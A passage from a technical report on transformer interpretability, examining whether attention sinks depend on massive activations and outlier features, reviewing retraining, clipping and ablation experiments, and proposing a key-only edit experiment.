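where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain. At $r = 0.9$, this limit is 44% of what it would be without the outlier. The model can thus control the strength of a token's other coordinates by adjusting a single value. In one model, the gain for the outlier coordinate was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most coordinates. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling. They think sinks do the same job in the softmax, where attention to a token with a small value vector reduces the contribution of all the others.

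Much of their evidence concerns outlier features, which they call residual sinks, rather than massive activations. Qwen3-Next, a model with gated attention, has weaker attention sinks than the other models they examined and no activation above 38.5. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model with learned sink logits, has neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens. Both models still have outlier features, so outlier features can exist without strong sinks, even in large production models. However, massive activations and strong sinks are both absent from these two models.

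Qiu and colleagues tested the rescaling idea by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In the table, "gated normalisation" means a gate added after each RMSNorm.

| Change to the recipe | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
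| DynamicTanh with both kinds of gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | training diverged |
| Gated attention, activations clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

These experiments did not measure sink rates, so they can't contradict the finding that sinks form without large outliers. They show that suppressing outliers can harm training and that gates prevent most of the harm. This fits the rescaling explanation, although gates could also help for other reasons.

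Two studies disagree on whether DynamicTanh makes a model worse. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it raised the loss by 0.252, which is about a 29% increase in perplexity. (The 0.259 printed in the paper is the difference from the model with gated attention.) Sun and colleagues found no such increase, with a perplexity of 10.0 compared with 10.1 for the baseline.

The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but DynamicTanh on its own converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both models, so their baseline did not benefit from a much higher rate. Zhu and LeCun, two of Sun's coauthors, also helped introduce DynamicTanh and may have known better how to tune it. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) found that DynamicTanh can help or hurt depending on the amount of training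 data, so neither result is likely to hold in every setting.

The clipping experiments come closest to showing that sinks and outliers cannot be separated, because they keep the standard architecture and only cap its activations. Training diverged with a cap of 100, whereas the query-key model of Sun and colleagues trained well with no activation above 92. But that model also had different normalisation, which may have made large values unnecessary. Capping alone removes large values without replacing them. With gated attention as a replacement, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

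The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A standard pre-norm model may need large activations to train stably at a high learning rate, even if sinks don't require them. The clipped models don't show whether sinks need large activations, because a run that diverges provides no evidence about sinks, and in the run that succeeded, a value of 1,000 could still dominate the first token's normalised vector.

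## What can these interventions not show?

Retraining experiments test whether transformers in general need outlier activations for attention sinks. Testing whether a particular trained model needs its outliers requires editing that model, and most such edits change much more than the outlier.

### Zeroing two values changes the whole vector

In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has outliers of about 2,557 and −1,507. Assume this time that its other 4,094 coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 0.5. (Sun and colleagues (2024) report a median magnitude of 0.2 for the whole hidden state, but a tenth of the values exceed 0.6, and large values count for more in a root-mean-square.) Zeroing the two outliers then changes RMSNorm's divisor from

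$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4 \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{\frac{4094 \times 0.5^2}{4096}} \approx 0.5,$$

so every other coordinate becomes about 93 times larger after normalisation. The exact factor depends on the assumption. If the other coordinates had a size of 0.2, it would be about 230. If the fifth-largest activation in the hidden state, 157, is also on the first token, the factor is only about 19, because that value then dominates what is left.

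The edit is therefore not local. If we ignore the learned gains, the normalised vectors before and after the edit have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so they are nearly perpendicular. The token's query, key and value all change, and so does the input to every later MLP block.

Shrinking the outliers by degrees doesn't avoid this, but it shows which change comes first:

| Both outliers divided by | Divisor | Larger outlier after RMSNorm | A value of 0.5 after RMSNorm |
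|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 54.8 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 52.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 37.5 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 16.3 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.00 |

Dividing the outliers by 30 barely changes their values in the input to attention, but makes the token's other coordinates in that input almost 30 times larger. If a sink weakened after this change, the cause would have to be the growth of the other coordinates, not the loss of the outlier.

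One remedy is to freeze the divisor at its value before the ablation. Let $P$ zero the outlier coordinates, $R(\mathbf{x})$ be the root mean square of $\mathbf{x}$, and $\Gamma$ be the learned gains. An ordinary ablation gives the attention block $\Gamma P\mathbf{x}/R(P\mathbf{x})$, while one with a frozen divisor gives it $\Gamma P\mathbf{x}/R(\mathbf{x})$.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Hybrid models replace most of their ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which stores the preceding text in a fixed-size memory. The remaining ordinary layers, called full attention, still have sinks. In two such models, the researchers edited the first token's vector at the input of every full-attention layer and measured mean accuracy on four retrieval tasks.

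| Edit to the first token | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest coordinates set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| The same, with the divisor frozen | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Four largest set to their mean over the prompt | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four random coordinates set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |

Freezing the divisor recovered almost half of the lost accuracy in the smaller model and increased the loss in the larger one. The rescaling therefore affects the result but doesn't account for all of the damage. Su and colleagues did not report what happened to the sinks.

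Freezing the divisor has a side effect too. In the LLaMA2-7B example, it would leave the first token with a normalised vector of length 0.7 instead of 64, so its key and value would be close to zero. A sink could survive one edit and not the other, because the ordinary ablation tests what happens when the token loses its outliers and its other coordinates return to normal size, while the frozen version keeps those coordinates as small as before and tests what heads read directly from the outliers.

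Editing only the input to the key projection addresses a different part of the problem, because it leaves the token's query, value and residual stream intact. Ran-Milo and colleagues came close to this in GPT-2 by zeroing key weights, so the 65% that survived is easier to interpret than most of the other results.

### Values the model never encounters

A trained model has never processed a first token without its outliers, so removing them could make its sinks disappear as part of a general breakdown. The result also depends heavily on the replacement value, which can be zero, an average or, in resample ablation, a value from another input.

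Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on a single scale. Suppose an activation has the value $a$ on one input and $a'$ on another, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing $a$ with $v$ is then a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation keeps its value, 0 if it is set to the midpoint, and −1 if it takes its value from the other input. A dose above 1 or below −1 puts the activation outside the range between its values on the two inputs. Zeroing an activation gives a dose that depends on $m$ and $\Delta$, so the experimenter doesn't choose it.

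Ahmad and colleagues did not apply the scale to massive activations, but we can. If LLaMA2-7B's larger outlier is 2,486 in one text and 2,627 in another, a difference of one standard deviation, zeroing it is a dose of about 36. If we instead compare the first token with an ordinary token, where the same coordinate is about 0.2, zeroing is a dose of almost exactly −1. Zero is therefore a normal value for this coordinate on ordinary tokens, but the model has never processed a first token with that value.

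Less drastic replacements often keep the outlier. Its average over texts is still massive, and so is a value taken from the first token of another text. Optimal ablation, a newer method, uses the constant that least harms the model's performance. In LLaMA2-7B that constant would presumably also be massive, since replacing the outliers with their averages did practically no harm.

"Mean ablation" can refer to opposite edits. Averaging a coordinate over texts keeps the outlier, but in the hybrid models, Su and colleagues averaged each coordinate over the tokens of one prompt, which removes most of it. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt had a value of 2,557 and the rest had 0.2, the average would be 2.8. Such an average is closer than zero to the outlier's normal value, yet in the larger hybrid model, using it lowered accuracy more than zeroing did.

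Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, show how widely such damage can spread. They trained a small GPT on Shakespeare. Zeroing its four largest activations lowered its next-token accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 63.67%. They also applied small perturbations to the token embeddings, chosen to be the most likely to change the prediction. The intact model kept its prediction 59.38% of the time, and the model without its four largest activations only 1.95% of the time.

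They explain this through the points at which an MLP's units switch on or off. A unit with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ switches where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = 0$, and the distance of an input $\mathbf{x}$ from that boundary is

$$\frac{|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}.$$

A very large coordinate in $\mathbf{x}$ can keep this distance large for many units at once. After the ablation, the number of boundaries close to an input rose from 11.65 to 43.09 on the paper's measure, so a small change in the input could switch more units. The proof covers a network without attention or normalisation, so it is only suggestive for transformers, but the measurements come from the GPT itself.

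Fahradyan and colleagues did not measure attention. The large coordinates in their GPT occur on all tokens, so they are what this report calls outlier features. The random edit is again a weak control because it does no damage.

A better control would do the same amount of damage by other means. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such controls for attention heads in GPT-2 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which tested whether removing three particular heads makes a known set of backup heads important. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the original three in damage to task performance, change in the model's output, and depth in the network. Their method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time with the original three removed, but only about 40% of the time with the matched sets removed, which is no better than chance.

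The equivalent test for sinks would be to find other edits to the first token that raise the model's loss as much as zeroing the outliers does. If the sinks survived those edits, damage alone could not explain why they disappear after zeroing.

### Other components can compensate

A sink that survives an ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, because the rest of the network may make up for the missing part, which researchers call "self-repair". Gong and colleagues give an example from GPT-2. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name. The correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 in raw output score. Removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Judging the three heads by that small change would suggest that they hardly matter.

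Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the ablation, but Ahmad and colleagues think a network can appear to repair itself without any dormant components activating. They gradually weakened the main signal in four language models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured how 81 units and directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed significantly and roughly linearly as the signal weakened. Of those 68, 52 already opposed the signal in the intact model, so weakening it also reduces their opposition, which looks like repair.

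*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) supports this view because it reports that layers correct one another on nearly all tokens in ordinary forward passes. Under either explanation, the sink attention that remains after an ablation reflects both the missing outlier and the network's response to losing it.

With massive activations, normalisation alone can produce a dormant backup. While the outliers are present, an ordinary coordinate of LLaMA2-7B's first token has a value of about 0.01 when it enters attention, and deleting it has almost no effect on the sink. Removing the outliers raises that value to about 1. If the coordinate distinguishes first tokens from others, heads could then use it to find the sink. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

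One outlier can also compensate for the loss of another. If only the larger outlier in the LLaMA2-7B example is zeroed, the smaller one's normalised value changes from −32 to −64, and it still dominates the vector. This may explain a result from one of the 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid models, in which every twelfth layer uses full attention. Zeroing the largest coordinate before each full-attention layer changed mean accuracy on ten tasks only from 62.5% to 62.6%. Zeroing two gave 61.1%, but zeroing four gave 25.9%. An experimenter who stopped at two would have concluded that this model hardly needs its outliers. In a model with full attention in every sixth layer, zeroing two coordinates did more harm than zeroing four, so damage doesn't always increase with the number zeroed.

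Blocks that normally remove an outlier also complicate these interventions. Su and colleagues followed one coordinate through a hybrid model. Layer 11 writes a large value to it, the full-attention heads in layer 12 use the token as a sink, and layer 12 then adds a value of opposite sign that mostly cancels the outlier. Unless that cancelling value depends on the outlier, deleting the outlier first would create a new one of opposite sign. Recording the coordinate after every block would reveal this, and would also show whether a later block had written the original value again.

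To find backups, the method that Gong and colleagues used for heads could be adapted to sinks. Let $a(M)$ be the average attention to the first token after removing a set $M$ of coordinates from its vector, $O$ the outliers, and $u$ some other group of coordinates. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[a(O) - a(O \cup u)\big] - \big[a(\varnothing) - a(u)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing $u$ when the outliers are gone, and the second is the effect of removing it when they are present. A positive difference means the sink depends more on $u$ when the outliers are gone. In GPT-2, a natural choice for $u$ is the rest of the first token's position signal, since much of the sink remains when the outliers no longer reach the keys.

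### One cause can produce both

An edit upstream of both the outlier and the sink can't show which of them depends on the other. The LLaMA3 8B ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had this problem, because the attention heads might then have lacked either the outlier or another feature from the MLP.

The two explanations make different predictions only if the experimenter varies the outlier and the rest of the MLP's output separately:

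| Outlier values | Rest of the MLP's output | Prediction if heads need the outlier | Prediction if heads need another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | sink | sink |
| removed | removed | no sink | no sink |
| kept | removed | sink | no sink |
| removed | kept | no sink | sink |

Removing the whole output compares only the first two rows, which have identical predictions. The third row is the rescue experiment described earlier. The fourth requires freezing the divisor or editing only the keys, because otherwise the rest of the output would change in size. A sink in three of the four rows would mean that either source alone is enough to produce it.

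Ablations of finished models are even less informative about causes in training, where sinks may produce outliers, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* argues. The paper proves that RMSNorm keeps the gradient passing back to $\mathbf{x}$ below any chosen limit $\tau$ if

$$R(\mathbf{x}) \ge \frac{g_{\max}}{\tau}\,\|\mathbf{g}_y\|,$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest gain and $\mathbf{g}_y$ is the gradient arriving at RMSNorm's output. If a sink makes that gradient ten times larger, a token vector ten times larger is enough to keep it within the same limit. The sink could create this pressure for the outlier during training and still depend on it in the finished model.

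An experiment with hybrid models supports the idea that outliers develop during training in response to attention. Su and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models with a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late. In each case, the outlier developed immediately before that layer. This pattern is hard to explain if outliers arise independently of attention, but it doesn't show that the layer's sink needs the outlier to form.

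Sun and colleagues (2026) think outliers and sinks occur together because of incidental interactions between parts of the standard architecture, with normalisation as the main link. They base this on retrained models, not on ablations of finished ones.

### Few models, few texts, mostly one token

Most experiments that measured attention after removing outliers used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some experiments also used very little text. Puccetti and colleagues compared attention maps for only one pair of sentences, and Li used eight sequences. Sink strength varies with the prompt, so an ablation's effect could vary too.

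Newer architectures may differ more fundamentally. In the 12 public hybrid models that Su and colleagues examined, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, massive activations rise before full-attention layers. They fall further between these layers when the layers are more widely spaced. In 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids, massive activations kept 7 to 27% of their height between peaks when every twelfth layer used full attention, compared with 78 to 93% when every third layer did. If an experimenter zeroed the massive activations only once in a hybrid with widely spaced full-attention layers, a later layer could produce the next peak.

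Hybrid models also make it harder to decide which token to edit, because the token with the largest activation changes more often from layer to layer. Su and colleagues therefore identified the sink by attention instead of activation size. For each text, they averaged the attention each token receives from later tokens across all heads and full-attention layers, then followed the token with the highest average. Doing this before and after an ablation would also show whether the ablation moves the sink.

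### A design that would isolate the outlier

A cleaner experiment would edit only the first token's key. The experimenter could start by running only the intact model, once, and storing the queries, keys and normalised vectors from every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the texts should contain no periods or newlines, so that only the first token carries outliers.

Let $\tilde{x}_{1,c}$ be the first token's normalised value at coordinate $c$, including the learned gain, and let $\mathbf{w}_c$ be the row of a head's key matrix that multiplies it. The outlier coordinates $O$ contribute

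$$c_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\;\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \sum_{c \in O} \tilde{x}_{1,c}\,\mathbf{w}_c$$

to the score $s_{i,1}$ that token $i$ gives the first token. (Llama models rotate both vectors by position before taking the product.) If the experimenter removes a fraction $f$ of that contribution, the attention weight becomes

$$A_{i,1}(f) = \frac{e^{\,s_{i,1} - f c_i}}{e^{\,s_{i,1} - f c_i} + \sum_{m=2}^{i} e^{\,s_{i,m}}}.$$

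One pass through the intact model is therefore enough to calculate the effect of every dose from 0 to 1, for each head and each attending token. No later block responds to the edit, so neither compensation nor a general breakdown can affect the result.

The experimenter should report the whole curve for each head, because the usual threshold of 0.3 could hide a large change or exaggerate a small one. Comparing $c_i$ with the first token's lead in score over the others would also help. In the earlier example with 63 other tokens, a lead of 5 gives the first token a weight of 0.70. Removing the outliers lowers that weight to 0.04 if they contribute 4 of the 5 points, but only to 0.46 if they contribute 1.

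This calculation keeps the original divisor, so the first token's other coordinates stay tiny. A second version should recompute the divisor without the outliers, but use the result only for the key. Comparing the two shows what the outliers do by shrinking everything else:

| Divisor kept | Divisor recomputed for the key | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| sink disappears | sink disappears | the head needs the outliers to form its sink |
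| sink survives | sink disappears | the outliers support the sink by shrinking the other coordinates |
| sink disappears | sink survives | the head can recognise the token from its other coordinates at normal size |
| sink survives | sink survives | the head doesn't need the outliers to form its sink |

Two controls would go with both versions. The first replaces the first token's key with the first token's key from another text. This should change almost nothing, because outlier tokens have nearly the same key in every text. The second subtracts from the key a vector as long as the outliers' contribution but pointing in another direction. The experimenter has to construct this vector, because deleting other coordinates is unlikely to produce a change of the right size. Su and colleagues searched two hybrid models for four ordinary coordinates whose deletion would come within 5% of the effect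 of deleting the four largest, and found none at any of 4,096 attention inputs per model.

The experimenter would only then apply the key edit in all layers of a running model. As with the key edit in GPT-2, the first token's vector would not change, so any difference from the stored calculation must come from changes in the other tokens. At this stage, other edits that raise the loss by the same amount can serve as controls for general damage. The experimenter should also measure attention to every position, on texts of several lengths.

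LLaMA3 8B and Pythia 410M would be good models to start with, since removing early MLP outputs eliminated the sinks in LLaMA3 8B but not in Pythia 410M. If LLaMA3 8B kept its sinks under both versions of the key edit, the earlier ablation must have removed them by changing something other than what heads read from the first token's outliers.
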